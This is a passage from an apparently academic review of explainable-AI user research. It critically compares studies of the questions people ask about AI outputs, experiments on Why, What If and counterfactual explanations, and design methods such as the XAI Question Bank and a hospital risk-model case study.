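When an interface already shows an explanation, people move on to the next question, as they do with other information. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), people without AI expertise discussed explanations of a model's predictions. They asked how the explanation was produced and how the method worked, and once they understood the explanation, they wanted others to compare it with. Counting questions in an interface that already explains its outputs therefore can't measure how much people would want a first explanation.

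### Expected and unexpected behaviour

About half of the Why and Why Not questions in the StarCraft study came from something the viewers hadn't expected, such as a large army standing idle in a corner. Five of the ten pairs asked no such questions, and a member of one of them said, "This is a standard build." This pattern matches Lim and Dey's finding about inappropriate behaviour. Participants in the planning study often had a better plan in mind when they asked a question. One asked why the son had swapped places with the fisherman in a boat, when the fisherman should have picked up the daughter.

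The robot videos came from public demonstrations, which tend to show robots succeeding. Only a few of the written reports included a failure, such as a broken plate. Wachowiak and colleagues say they would like to add videos in which the robot makes a mistake or breaks a social norm. Their 9.8% for Why is probably too low for a robot that has just made a mistake.

*How the Experts Do It* suggests two reasons commentators rarely explained why players made their moves. The audience may have been expert enough to find most moves unsurprising. Or it may have wanted explanations that the commentators had no time to give, because they would have had to connect the present to an earlier event while the match continued. Penney and colleagues took the commentators' many What answers as a sign that their own viewers' questions were typical. But if the commentators lacked time to explain why, their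 answers are weak evidence of what people wanted to know.

### Tasks, users and instructions

People's questions depend at least as much on what they are trying to do as on what they see. The workshop participants wanted to get good code from a model, so their most common questions were about what they could give it. "Input" here means the kinds of prompt the model can handle, a third meaning of the word after the current input values and the training data. A loan applicant can't choose what kind of input to give, because the form fixes it. What If questions were the least common, perhaps because a programmer can change the prompt and see what happens.

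People's questions also vary with how familiar they are with a system. Krarup and colleagues cite a study by Haynes, Cohen and Ritter in which people operating an unfamiliar pilot simulation tool most often asked for definitions. In the robot study, 23.3% of the questions from people with little experience of robots were about details of the task, compared with 15.7% from more experienced people, who asked more about potential problems and how the robot made decisions. The experienced group had only 24 people.

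The chatbot's users came mostly from the data-science community, which may help explain why they asked What If almost as often as Why. The chatbot could also draw a chart in reply to a What If question, and some users may have seen a demonstration of it beforehand. Kuźba and Biecek say that the interface suggested only one of the questions they counted, "What do you know about me?", which came third. Even so, the count for What If may be too low, because some users changed the passenger's details themselves and asked for a new prediction each time.

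A survey's instructions can skew its counts. Wachowiak and colleagues asked participants for two questions that the robot would have to answer by explaining itself, then for two more that went beyond the video. The second request invites questions about what else the robot can do, and questions about abilities were the second-largest category, at 12.6%.

Krarup and colleagues restricted two of their three videos to questions about decisions or actions in the plan, but this restriction probably isn't the reason people asked so many why-questions. For the video without it, 65 of 67 questions were why-questions, an even larger share than for the other two.

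### How researchers sorted the questions

Some of the differences come from how researchers sorted the questions, not from what people asked. Kuźba and Biecek counted "How was this calculated?" as a Why question because the user wanted the reasons for a prediction. Krarup and colleagues sorted by the question word, so they would have counted it as How. Researchers put a similar question from the code workshops, "How did the AI recognize the function from comments in this task?", under Why/Why Not.

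In the robot study, the rank of Why depends a lot on which questions the researcher counts as Why. The study has separate categories for "how did you know" (6.4%) and "how did you decide" (5.4%). Adding both to Why would bring it to 21.6%, just ahead of the category that came first, but some of these questions don't belong there because they are about the robot in general, such as how it tells clean dishes from dirty ones.

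The StarCraft study's What category is very broad, covering anything the player did and anything about the state of the game. Wachowiak and colleagues divide similar ground into details of the task, the state of the surroundings and time, which together account for 36% of their questions. The gap between 73% and 21.4% therefore exaggerates the difference between the two groups of people. Some of the StarCraft questions could also have been put in other categories, since a viewer who says "What the hell was that?" about a strange troop movement may well want a reason.

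Kuźba and Biecek found only one "contrastive" question, but they used the word only for questions about why two passengers had different predictions. They put "Why is my chance so low?" under Why, even though the user presumably expected a higher chance. Their low count therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Miller's claim that why-questions are usually contrastive. In the robot study, 28% of the why-questions named an alternative explicitly.

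A few talkative participants can also dominate an average. Two of the ten StarCraft pairs asked 140 of the 202 questions, and two other pairs asked one question each. The main result still holds without the two most talkative pairs, since 45 of the remaining 62 questions (73%) were also What questions.

### Common questions and important ones

Wachowiak and colleagues also had people rate the importance of their own questions from 1 to 5. Questions about potential problems, such as what the robot would do if it dropped something, made up only 6.1% of the collection but had the highest average rating, 4.01. Why-questions averaged 3.58, the second-lowest of the 12 categories. Every category averaged above 3.5, so the differences are modest, but the gap between why-questions and questions about potential problems was statistically significant.

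So people may rarely ask a question that matters a great deal to them. What If showed the same pattern in 2009, and most of the potential-problem questions were what-ifs. The low rating for Why needs more caution, because people were rating questions about robots that had mostly done their chores properly. If eggs belong in the fridge, "Why did you put the eggs in the fridge?" isn't an urgent question.

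### What imagined scenarios cannot show

People who take part in a survey have agreed to spend time thinking about questions, and the robot study required its participants to ask four for each scenario, whether or not they wanted to ask any. Users of the Titanic chatbot could ask what they liked, and Why came up in only 73 of 621 conversations, although the chatbot existed to explain a model. People who are busy with something else would presumably ask even less. In *XAIR*'s survey, 89.7% of respondents wanted explanations, but only 13.8% wanted them all the time, and most preferred them only when needed. These answers are also respondents' predictions about their own behaviour, made while looking at a picture.

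In a written scenario, respondents also learn what the system did. The phone's owner had no question to ask until she found out, an hour later, that it had held back her sister's message, and she might never have noticed if her sister had written again. A survey that begins with "your phone has held back a message" skips the step of noticing, so it can overstate how often people would ask about mistakes in practice.

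People using a system can also raise questions that researchers didn't foresee. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) added 11 questions to the XAI Question Bank after people working with an AI system repeatedly raised needs that the bank didn't cover.

Finally, surveys usually record what people ask when they first encounter a system. Krarup and colleagues describe a project to automate drilling in which users at first asked mainly about the planner's model, to check that it was correct. Once they understood and trusted the model, they asked about particular actions and possible alternatives. Wachowiak and colleagues expect a similar change with household robots, from questions about what the robot can do to questions about why it did something differently today. A survey of new users would miss most of these later questions.

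## Experiments on which answers improve understanding

To learn which answers teach people how a system works, researchers have to explain the system to people and then test them, because surveys can show only which questions people ask and which answers appeal to them. Lim, Dey and Avrahami ran two online experiments of this kind for the first of their 2009 papers, with 53 participants in one and 158 in the other.

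### The 2009 experiments

The system used a decision tree learned from data to turn three inputs into one of two outputs. Participants first saw 24 examples with their inputs and outputs. Some received no explanation, and the others received one type throughout: Why, Why Not, How To or What If. Participants then answered test questions about the system without the explanations.

In the first experiment, the system was a wearable device that used body temperature, heart rate and pace to decide whether its wearer was exercising. Everyone knows that exercise raises the heart rate, so participants without explanations could answer some questions by common sense. Participants with explanations could also ignore a rule that contradicted what they already believed. Both effects make the groups look more alike, and the test could not separate what people had learned from what they knew before. For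 the second experiment, Lim, Dey and Avrahami replaced the meaningful names with letters. The main results were:

| Explanation | Correct answers | Trust rating | Time per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Why | 80.0% | 3.26 | 26.3 seconds |
| Why Not | 74.2% | 3.0 | 22.0 seconds |
| None | 61.7% | 2.46 | 17.0 seconds |

Compared with no explanation, Why answers reduced the share of participants' wrong answers from 38.3% to 20.0%. The improvements in accuracy and trust were both significant. The 5.8-point gap between Why and Why Not answers is weaker evidence. Lim, Dey and Avrahami concluded that Why Not answers led to poorer understanding than Why answers, but still to adequate performance.

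The Why group also took about 55% longer per answer than the group without explanations, so it gave fewer correct answers per minute (1.8 versus 2.2). Neither group could see explanations by then, but applying a remembered rule probably takes longer than going by a general impression. The lower rate might matter to someone sorting hundreds of unimportant messages, but not to someone for whom a mistake would be serious.

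### Why the other answers did worse

With only two outputs, a Why Not answer contains the same information as a Why answer. Suppose the output is *p* if A is above 5 and B is at most 3, and *q* otherwise. For an input with A = 7 and B = 2, the answer to "Why *p*?" is that A is above 5 and B is at most 3. The answer to "Why not *q*?" is that A is not 5 or less and B is not above 3. The second answer is harder to use, because the reader has to turn two negated conditions into a rule about when *p* occurs. People probably had this difficulty while studying the examples. In the test, the Why Not group answered faster than the Why group, which suggests that the Why Not group had fewer rules to apply.

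So the result may reflect the wording as much as the question type, and an interface could phrase the same Why Not answer without the negations. The participants also had no expectation of their own for the answer to correct, since they were looking at the letters *p* and *q* and the foil was just the other letter. A phone's owner who expected her sister's message to ring already has a foil in mind, and a Why Not answer addresses it directly.

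How To answers listed general conditions for an output without tying them to an example. They helped people recognize the form of the rules, for instance that the system compared inputs with fixed limits, but not the rules themselves. Readers have to remember the whole list and work out which part applies to each case, whereas a Why answer appears next to the one case it explains.

What If answers did no better than no explanation at all. Participants entered input values and saw the output, so each answer amounted to one more example like the 24 everyone had already seen. How much participants could learn from another example depended on the values they chose. Suppose an input runs from 0 to 100 and the output changes at some unknown point. Seven trials that each halve the remaining range would locate that point to within one unit, while seven values picked at random would leave a range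 of about 22 units on average. The participants chose their values poorly, and an input name like A gave them no hint about what to try.

### Whether Why works and What If does not

The design of these experiments can't support a conclusion nearly as strong as the usual one, that Why answers improve understanding and What If answers don't.

The model was small enough for 24 examples to show every path three times, since a tree that tests each of three inputs at most once has no more than eight paths. People who received a Why answer with every example could therefore see every part of the model, which is what a How answer is supposed to show. A tree ten tests deep can have 1,024 paths, and 24 Why answers would cover at most about 2% of them.

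The participants also had no reason to prefer one output. A phone's owner who wants her sister's messages to ring knows which changes to try, such as a quiet room or an empty calendar, and she can stop once one works. In Norman's terms, What If and How To questions mainly concern execution, whereas the 2009 tests measured evaluation. In a fairer test of What If, people would get a case with an unwanted output and try to change that output.

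Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) came closer to such a test in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*. They recruited 202 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of the 199 who passed an attention check. The participants studied a linear model that sorted applicants to a master's programme into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept. Each applicant had 15 attributes, such as grades and test scores.

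A control group saw only a list of the attributes, and the other participants each used one of four interfaces. Two interfaces showed fixed profiles of applicants, and the other two let people change any value in a profile and see the new decision, which is a What If answer. One interface of each kind also had a bar chart showing how much each attribute contributed to the decision. The chart marked the thresholds between the four decisions, which most displays of feature attributions omit.

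The test had 12 questions. Some asked for the algorithm's decision about an applicant, and others asked which of two changes would improve an applicant's chances more. To limit the effect of prior knowledge, Cheng and colleagues hid the names of three attributes and asked what raising each one would do. This kept the rest of the task realistic, but one participant said that the "mystery variables" made it impossible to trust the algorithm fully.

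The average scores, calculated from the published regression results, were:

| Interface | Correct answers out of 12 | Extra time compared with the control group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List of attributes (control) | 4.6 | – |
| Fixed profiles | 5.2 | 1.1 minutes |
| Fixed profiles and bar chart | 6.0 | 2.7 minutes |
| Adjustable profile | 6.9 | 5.2 minutes |
| Adjustable profile and bar chart | 7.5 | 7.1 minutes |

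An interface that answered only What If questions raised the score by half, and its users scored about one question higher than people who had fixed profiles with attributions. This is the opposite of the 2009 ranking. The paper's text describes all four interfaces as significantly better than the control page, but its results table shows no significant gain for fixed profiles alone.

The paper also reports that people with adjustable profiles got two more answers right, but the group averages differ by 1.5 to 1.8. The larger estimate seems to count the control group among the people with fixed profiles, which makes the benefit look bigger. Even the smaller estimate is a substantial gain on a 12-question test.

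Several differences from the 2009 experiment could explain why What If did so much better. In a linear model, raising a test score changes the total by the same amount for every applicant, so people can learn a general rule from one trial, whereas in a decision tree the effect of one input depends on the others. Most of the attributes had familiar names, which helped people choose what to try, and correct answers earned a bonus of up to $3. People with adjustable profiles also spent longer on the task.

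Participants who could adjust profiles may have had a further advantage. Cheng and colleagues describe the extra minutes as time spent using the interfaces to answer the quiz. If participants could still adjust profiles during the quiz, they could find some answers by trying them. The scores would then partly measure what people could do with the tool rather than what they had learned from it. For a loan applicant who has a What If form to use, what she can do with it may be more useful to measure.

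### Explaining a larger model

The model in the 2009 experiments was small enough for Why answers to reveal all of it. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, studied a much larger model, a music recommender. The recommender found 15 listeners with similar tastes among 200,000, used them to pick artists, and then used 100 combined decision trees to choose songs by those artists.

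Kulesza and colleagues gave seventeen people printed explanations of a song recommender, based on Lim and Dey's question types, and varied how complete the explanations were, meaning how much of the system they covered. Participants listened to up to eight recommended songs and said why they thought the system had chosen each one. Everyone received a list of the song features the system used (Inputs) and sheets on why it had chosen the artist and the song (Why). The more complete versions showed more of the similar listeners and added how certain the system was (Certainty), and the most complete also included an overview of the whole process (How).

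The experiment separately varied soundness, meaning how truthful each part of the explanation was. The soundest explanations showed decision trees that the recommender used. The medium version showed a single tree that imitated all 100 of the recommender's trees, and the least sound version showed a tree with only one test, such as how danceable a song was.

The researchers scored each person by counting correct statements about the recommender and subtracting incorrect ones, then converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10. People who received explanations that were both sound and complete had three of the four highest scores. Those who received sound but incomplete explanations had some of the lowest. Most people who received the medium version also scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected it to be the best compromise.

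All 17 participants received Why answers, so the study can't show whether Why answers are better than none. It suggests that Why answers about a large model don't help people understand the model as a whole. People looked at the Why sheet for nearly every song and often described a single feature as the reason for a recommendation. They used the How sheet much less, but half of those who used it described the process correctly, a larger share than for any other sheet. The How To answers of 2009 had a similar benefit because they conveyed what kind of rules the system used.

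Making an answer available was not enough to prevent misunderstanding. Every participant assumed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though the Inputs sheet listed every feature. One participant had read the list several times and still asked whether the computer considered the lyrics. Only two participants mentioned certainty, once each.

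Each group had four or five people, so a couple of attentive listeners could have produced the whole pattern. The scoring also favoured the more complete explanations, because people who had read a description of the process could repeat it. The observations of how people used the sheets are more convincing than the ranking of the groups.

### Four outcomes that can diverge

Better understanding and higher trust went together in 2009, which makes it tempting to treat them as one benefit. Experimenters have since measured at least four outcomes:

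- Understanding is what a person knows about the system. Researchers test it by asking her to predict or explain outputs.
- Trust is her willingness to depend on the system. Researchers ask her to rate it, or count how often she follows the system's advice.
- Satisfaction is how pleased she is with the system or with its explanations.
- Task performance is how well she does the job that the system is meant to help with.

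An explanation can improve one outcome, such as understanding, trust or decision quality, and leave another unchanged or make it worse. A loan officer who fully understands a bad model can predict its mistakes, and this ought to lower her trust in it. If she follows the model anyway, her decisions will be as bad as its outputs.

In the admissions experiment, understanding rose but trust did not. Average trust ratings for the four interfaces were all within a quarter of a point of the control group's on a seven-point scale. Some participants objected to an algorithm deciding who gets into a university at all, and explaining how it worked could not resolve that objection. One called the algorithm reliable but was "still uneasy about the idea of a machine making the final decision". The 2009 participants had no similar reason to care whether the output was one letter or another, so their higher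 trust after Why answers may not carry over to decisions about people's lives.

People can also misjudge their own understanding. The bar chart of attributions improved test scores but not people's ratings of how well they understood the algorithm. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart made the algorithm look more complicated, so people thought they knew less than they did. An evaluation that relied on those ratings would not have shown the chart's benefit.

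In the music study, better understanding did not always come with more trust or satisfaction. People with complete but unsound explanations had the second-highest average score for understanding, and they were the most positive that reading the explanations was worth the effort. Yet the three lowest trust scores came from this group. Some of them could tell that danceability or loudness alone couldn't explain every recommendation. Across all participants, those who understood the recommender better were slightly less satisfied with its recommendations. In the 2009 rating survey, too, people who got a Why answer were less satisfied than people who got none.

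Lim and Dey found in 2011 that the effect of explanations on trust can depend on how certain the system is. In a large controlled study, they compared people's impressions of an application that inferred location and one that recognized sounds. Explanations improved those impressions when the application was highly certain, but worsened them when it behaved appropriately but displayed low certainty. For example, if a phone correctly holds back a message and then shows that its certainty was only 55%, its owner may think less of it. Her lower opinion may be justified, because a phone with 55% certainty will often be wrong. But a designer who measured only trust would conclude that the explanation had failed.

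### Attributions against counterfactuals

Recent experiments have compared feature attributions, which designers usually offer as answers to Why, with counterfactuals, which answer How to Be That. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people decided whether to grant loans. They practised on eight applications and then judged eight more. One group had no help. Another saw a model's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its overall accuracy. Four other groups saw all this plus a different kind of explanation each: three similar cases, SHAP attributions, an anchor rule, or three counterfactuals from DiCE.

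Cau and Spano had expected attributions to help most, but attributions did not improve accuracy over the other conditions. Counterfactuals did improve accuracy, even though people found them less understandable, so asking only which explanations were easy to understand would have underrated them. When the model was right, people who saw counterfactuals agreed with it more often and found the decisions easier.

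Accuracy here means task performance, or how often people made the right loan decision. Participants didn't have to predict what the model would do, so the result doesn't directly contradict the 2009 advantage for Why answers. It does show that Why answers given as attributions may not help people decide when to follow a model.

The experiment also shows how a Certainty answer can mislead. People relied more on the model when it displayed high confidence. But the researchers had deliberately included more mistakes than the model usually made, and among the eight applications, its high-confidence predictions were right two times out of four and its low-confidence predictions three times out of four. Anyone guided by confidence would therefore have trusted the less accurate predictions. The music listeners ignored certainty when they tried to explain a recommendation, whereas the loan participants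 acted on it, so certainty seems to influence reliance more than understanding.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, tested understanding, reliance and task performance with the same people. They randomly assigned 236 participants to no explanation, SHAP attributions, a single counterfactual, or an interval counterfactual, which gives a range of values for each feature instead of one exact value. The model predicted Dutch house prices from ten features, and each participant went through three blocks:

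1. For 20 houses, they saw the model's prediction and any explanation, then estimated the true price.
2. For another 20, they saw only the features and guessed both the true price and the model's prediction. They saw the right answers and the explanation afterwards.
3. For 30 more, they chose whether to let the model estimate the price or do it themselves. In half of these cases, three features were hidden.

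In the first block, people with interval counterfactuals estimated prices significantly better than people without explanations. Attributions and single counterfactuals did not significantly improve the estimates. In the second block, no explanation made a significant difference to either guess. In the third block, people with interval counterfactuals let the model make the estimate significantly more often, but only when they could see all the features.

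Participants could see the model's prediction in the first block, which the paper presents as evidence of model understanding. They could improve their estimates by staying closer to that prediction, without learning how the model worked. The second block is the better test of understanding because participants had to predict the model's output, and the explanations didn't help them do so. The results therefore support interval counterfactuals as an aid to task performance and reliance, but not as a way to teach people how the model works.

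The paper's claim that intervals are clearly superior to the other explanations is also too strong. Intervals differed significantly from no explanation, and the difference for single counterfactuals narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.079), but the types of explanation did not differ significantly from each other. The experiment also cannot show whether the extra reliance was wise in general. Following the model tended to give smaller errors here, but Röber and colleagues did not vary its accuracy, so people with intervals might have followed a worse model just as readily.

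Neither experiment reproduces the 2009 advantage for Why, and one reason may be the form of the answer. A path through a small decision tree gives conditions that a reader can reuse on the next case, whereas SHAP values describe one house or loan and change with the next. People in the house-price experiment also had little time to find a pattern. They took about 25 minutes on average, including the opening survey, which leaves at most about 21 seconds for each of the 70 houses. The 2009 Why group spent 26 seconds on each test answer, with only three inputs to consider.

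The counterfactuals had a different weakness, because they all described changes that would lower the model's valuation of the house by 50,000. The researchers had chosen this foil, and no participant had asked about it. Someone who expected a higher price would have needed changes that raised the valuation.

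## How designers choose which questions to answer

An interface could answer every type of question, but each answer takes time to build and space on the screen. No type did best in every experiment, so designers can't rely on the same one for every interface. Researchers have proposed choosing by the circumstances of use, by the user's goal, or by asking users what they want to know.

### Choosing by circumstance

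Lim and Dey based their 2009 advice to designers on their surveys, in which the information people wanted varied with the scenario. They advised designers to consider the application's circumstances first, such as how critical the situation is and whether the application relies on outside data, and then to offer the information people had wanted in similar circumstances.

One example is UbiGreen, a phone application that detects how its owner travels and changes a picture on her screen when she chooses greener transport. The survey results suggest that UbiGreen would usually need little explanation, because nothing serious depends on the picture. But if it mistakes a bus ride for a car journey, its owner may well ask why the picture hasn't changed and may want to correct the mistake, so Why and Control would matter most in that case.

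The designer can follow this procedure without interviewing anyone, but she has to assume that her users want what survey respondents wanted from four other applications in 2009. She also has to describe the circumstances in advance, although they can change from one output to the next.

### Choosing by the user's goal

In 2019 Lim and colleagues started from what people want to do with an explanation. They adopted Miller's view that people seek explanations in order to learn, both by narrowing an event down to a few causes and by building a general picture that helps them predict and control what happens next. They distinguished three goals and worked out which question types would serve each:

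| Goal | Question types | What the user does with the answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find the cause of an output | Inputs, Why, Why Not | Looks for an odd input value, follows the rules or feature weights, or compares the output with the expected one |
| Generalize to similar cases | Certainty, When | Considers how likely the outcome is, or studies examples one at a time |
| Predict and control | How To, What If | Reads the conditions for an output, or tries out input values |

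An Inputs answer can reveal a mistake, such as the phone classifying the television's sound as voices. Lim and colleagues call this approach inefficient because a list of inputs doesn't direct the user to any particular one, but it lets her form her own hypotheses. They also suggest TCAV, which lets users test whether a concept of their own influenced the model. A Why answer would probably reveal the mistake faster, as long as it included the incorrect input.

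The links between goals and question types are looser than the table suggests. Lim and Dey later found that some people who wanted to know how a mobile application would behave in a new situation used What If, while others put the phone in that situation and read the Why answer. The phone's owner could likewise enter "quiet room" in a What If form, or switch off the television and see what happens. An interface that offered only What If would not support the second strategy.

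Lim and colleagues mention further goals, such as debugging a model and adjusting trust in it, but give no pathways for them. They derived their links from theories of reasoning and did not test them on users. Still, designers can use the table to spot a mismatch, such as a loan site that shows only feature weights to applicants who want to change the decision.

### The IBM interviews

The XAI Question Bank began as material for interviews that Liao and colleagues held with 20 design practitioners at IBM, who together worked on 16 AI products. Most of the products supported analysis or decisions in areas such as medicine and supply chains. About two thirds included some description of their data or algorithm, but only 37.5% included explanations of individual outputs.

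Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes. The practitioner picked a product and listed the questions its users would ask about the AI. The researchers then brought out six question cards, which covered the bank's nine categories, and a blank card for anything missing. They asked whether users had raised each kind of question and, if not, when users might. Practitioners who had time left sorted the cards by priority. The researchers coded 607 passages from the transcripts and identified 170 user questions, 124 of which fitted the bank's categories.

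#### Why and Why not

Questions about a particular output came up for every product, and practitioners often ranked them at the top. One practitioner, who worked on a supply-chain tool, explained that the reason for a predicted delay determines what the user does next. If bad weather is the cause, nothing will help, but a phone call might solve a smaller problem. A user who asks Why may therefore be looking for something to change, a goal that Lim and colleagues associate with How To and What If.

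Several practitioners had tools that could answer why questions but not why-not questions. Products that processed text usually highlighted the keywords behind an output. When the output was wrong, the highlights didn't explain the error and could make it harder to understand.

#### What if and How to be

The card covering What if, How to be that and How to still be this questions did not rank high, and practitioners mentioned only three user questions of these types. Few commercial products offered such explanations at the time.

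Once they saw the card, however, practitioners thought of uses for it. Supply-chain managers could adjust a recommendation and see the effect on costs, and chatbot users could learn how to phrase requests so that the chatbot would interpret them correctly. As with the 2009 surveys, people's interest in an idea they have just been shown doesn't mean they would use it often.

#### Performance

Practitioners repeatedly ranked Performance at the bottom, which surprised the researchers. The practitioners said that accuracy figures meant little to lay users, and that small differences wouldn't change anyone's behavior because users had to check the output anyway. Users needed to know whether the system was good enough for a particular purpose and what kinds of mistakes it made. Doctors looking for tumors, for example, will tolerate many false alarms because missing a tumor is much worse.

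The low ranking may also reflect the interests of product teams. Some practitioners hesitated to show accuracy figures because a system that did worse than those figures on users' own data might discourage them. Liao and colleagues note that product teams often worry that users will trust a system too little and hope explanations will increase adoption. A user who is held responsible for a wrong decision has more reason to ask about the system's failures than a company that wants her to keep using it.

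#### Input, Output and How

Questions about training data and outputs tended to arise when people started using a system. They covered sample size, possible biases, missing data, and whether a model would still work in new conditions. Most output questions were about how to make the best use of the result.

People responsible for quality control and users with a background in AI or analytics were more likely to ask How questions. Many of these questions were only about which features mattered most or whether the model used a certain feature, so a short list would often be enough. Designers could answer all the How questions in an introduction to the system and leave the space next to each output for answers to Why questions.

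#### Obstacles

Even when practitioners knew which questions mattered, they could not always get answers into a product:

- **Workflow:** Doctors using a medical imaging system cared most about not having their work interrupted, and every added explanation made the system less seamless.
- **Secrecy:** Teams had to protect proprietary data and avoid the legal or marketing problems that could follow from exposing an algorithm.
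- **Cost:** Explanations took time and money that teams with a release date were reluctant to spend.
- **Skills:** Designers found it hard to judge which user needs the available algorithms could meet.
- **Unwelcome answers:** An explanation could reveal reasoning that users considered wrong or outdated. One practitioner said a product could become a "victim of trying to be too transparent".

The last obstacle isn't always a good reason to withhold an explanation, because users are right to object to the reasoning if it really is outdated.

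#### What the interviews can establish

The interviews are better evidence of designers' difficulties than of users' questions, because the practitioners were reporting or imagining what users would ask. They all worked for one company, mostly on products for high-stakes tasks, so designers at other firms might have different experiences. The researchers give no figures for the card rankings, which came only from practitioners who had time to sort the cards.

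Practitioners included or ranked a card based on five factors: the user's motive, when the user asks, the type of algorithm or data, the decision at stake, and the user's knowledge and role. Liao and colleagues concluded that so many factors make users' needs difficult to specify in advance, which counts against relying on circumstances or goals alone. They recommended finding out what users ask about each product.

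### The question-driven design process

Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, turned that recommendation into a procedure. They developed it in workshops with 11 practitioners from one technology company and revised it after feedback from ten more. It has four steps:

1. **Elicit questions.** Designers ask users what they want to know about the AI, why they want to know it and what a good answer would look like.
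2. **Analyze them.** Designers sort the questions into categories, choose which to prioritize, and turn the users' reasons into requirements for the interface.
3. **Match them to methods.** Designers and AI engineers choose a way to answer each priority category, with the help of a table that maps question types to explanation methods.
4. **Design and evaluate.** The team builds a prototype, checks it against the requirements and revises it.

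In 2020, a team tried the whole process on a system for a large hospital. The system used a neural network to predict which patients were at risk of events such as an unplanned hospital stay, so that staff could adjust those patients' care.

#### Eliciting the questions

The team interviewed nine doctors and research nurses. They first asked how the clinicians assessed risk and discussed how an AI system might help, since people can hardly ask useful questions about a system if they don't know what it is for. The clinicians then said what they would want to understand about such a system and which questions it would have to answer before they felt comfortable using it.

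This produced 54 questions, between 3 and 12 per person. The clinician who asked 12 had extensive experience with AI systems. The team ranked the categories by the number of questions in each, which gives people who already know about AI more influence over the design. Counting each person once per category would avoid this.

#### Analyzing them

Four categories became priorities:

| Category | Clinicians who asked | Example | What the prototype showed |
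| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Why | 9 of 9 | What are this patient's main risk factors? | Features ranked by their contribution to the predicted risk |
| How to be that | 6 of 9 | Can I adjust this patient's care? | Changes that would lower the predicted risk, with links to resources |
| Data | 5 of 9 | Which medical conditions do patients in the training data have? | The data's source, size, demographics and limitations |
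| Performance | 4 of 9 | For which patients might the system work worse? | The uncertainty of each prediction |

The team derived five requirements from the reasons behind clinicians' questions. The interface should help clinicians learn about the patient, choose the next step, decide whether the patient needs more of their time, and judge whether a prediction is reliable. It should also increase their confidence in using the system. Clinicians asked Why for any of the first four reasons, so a designer can't infer a user's goal from the type of question alone.

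The fifth requirement is risky because an interface can make clinicians more confident in a model than they should be. In Cau and Spano's loan experiment, people relied more on high-confidence predictions even though those were right less often.

#### Matching them to methods

For "Why" questions, the team reused feature-importance code from an earlier project instead of using LIME or SHAP. For "How to be that" questions, it chose the contrastive method CEM.

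The Performance questions were harder to answer. The engineers could have written general descriptions of where the model was less reliable, but they doubted that these would be accurate or useful. The team decided instead to display the model's uncertainty with each prediction. This can help a clinician spot a doubtful case, but not identify which patients the system works worse for, because a model can be wrong about a whole group while reporting low uncertainty. Practitioners in the IBM interviews had also dismissed confidence scores because users didn't know what to do with them.

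The hospital team had chosen the neural network before the design process began, which limited the available explanation methods. Liao and colleagues point out that a team starting earlier could let users' questions influence which model it chooses, for example by picking a simpler one that can produce the explanations users want.

#### Designing and evaluating

The first prototype listed the features that would most reduce a patient's predicted risk if changed. They included emergency department visits and mood disorders, which a clinician can't simply remove. One clinician had said in earlier interviews that suggestions must be realistic: "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July".

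The engineers then stopped CEM from suggesting features that nobody can change, and the team worked with health-care experts to link the remaining features to practical resources. "Pneumonia risk" led to information about a vaccine and a way to order it, and "smoking" led to programs for quitting.

This fixed a problem that began when the team sorted the questions. The clinicians had asked how to reduce a patient's risk, and the team put this under "How to be that", a category about changing the model's output. CEM can show that a patient with fewer past emergency visits would get a lower score, but deleting those visits from the record wouldn't improve the patient's health. The advice about vaccines and smoking came from medical knowledge outside the model. A designer who sorts questions into the bank's categories should therefore keep the original wording, so that the team can check whether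 its answer addresses what the user asked.

#### Whether the process leads to better interfaces

The hospital case shows that a team can carry out the process and that doing so can expose a bad design, but not that the finished interface helped clinicians more than one designed another way. The designers tested a prototype with the same nine participants, but Liao and colleagues withheld the final system and the last round of user research for proprietary reasons. In their second case, on crime analytics, the team had completed only the first half of the process.

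They also did not compare the process with any other procedure. In a proper test, several teams would design interfaces for the same model, some with the process and some without, and researchers would measure how well users understood the model or made decisions with it. The positive feedback in the paper came from practitioners who had helped develop the process, and concerned its usefulness to design teams. One data scientist said that everyone discussing explainable AI talks about LIME and SHAP. A process that makes teams consider other methods could be worthwhile, but each team still needs to find out whether those methods work better for its users.

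The survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) calls the mapping from questions to methods "very helpful" for selecting a method. This judgment concerns convenience for designers. Tests with users are rare throughout the field. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) estimated that only 0.7% of papers on explainable AI provide evidence from a human evaluation. The study searched for candidate papers by keyword, so it may have missed some that described their tests in unusual terms.

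### What each procedure would miss

In the hospital system, the choice of procedure would affect which questions designers answer. The system's predictions are about people's health and depend on outside records, so Lim and Dey's survey results would support giving clinicians plenty of information, especially reasons for surprising predictions. The 2019 pathways would add How To and What If, because clinicians want to lower the risk. Five of the nine clinicians asked about the data, but neither procedure would have led to an explanation of the training data, because neither of the underlying lists has a type for it.

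Designers who rely on the questions users volunteer will tend to leave out What If questions. These were not among the hospital team's priorities, although clinicians might have found it useful to see how the predicted risk changes with a patient's blood pressure.

For teams with little access to users, Liao and colleagues suggest showing the Question Bank to a few people as a checklist, or having the product team go through it themselves. A checklist can include questions that people wouldn't think of, but they can easily mark every question as important. If the product team fills it in, designers are back to guessing what users want.

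The IBM interviews suggest that it is better for users to list their own questions before they see the cards. The team could record which questions came up unprompted, put the answers to those on the main screen, and test answers to the others in a prototype to see whether anyone uses them.

### Cards, question banks and playbooks

Designers can now get the question types as a printable set of cards, *Explainable AI (XAI) Design Cards* (Bryan-Kinns, 2026), which lists the IBM interview study among its sources. A team using the cards first finds out what users need the AI for, and then what they want explained. The team then selects an explanation strategy for each need and finally chooses a display, such as a heatmap or a list of important features.

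The questions in *Explainable AI (XAI) Design Cards* are quite different from the priorities in the interviews. Five cards concern performance, including the system's limitations and typical mistakes, while only one is about why the AI produced a particular output. None covers Why Not or What If. "Contrastive explanation" appears only among the displays, so a team could complete its requirements without asking users what output they had expected. One card invites users to name any question the AI needs to answer, but their answers again depend on what they happen to think of.

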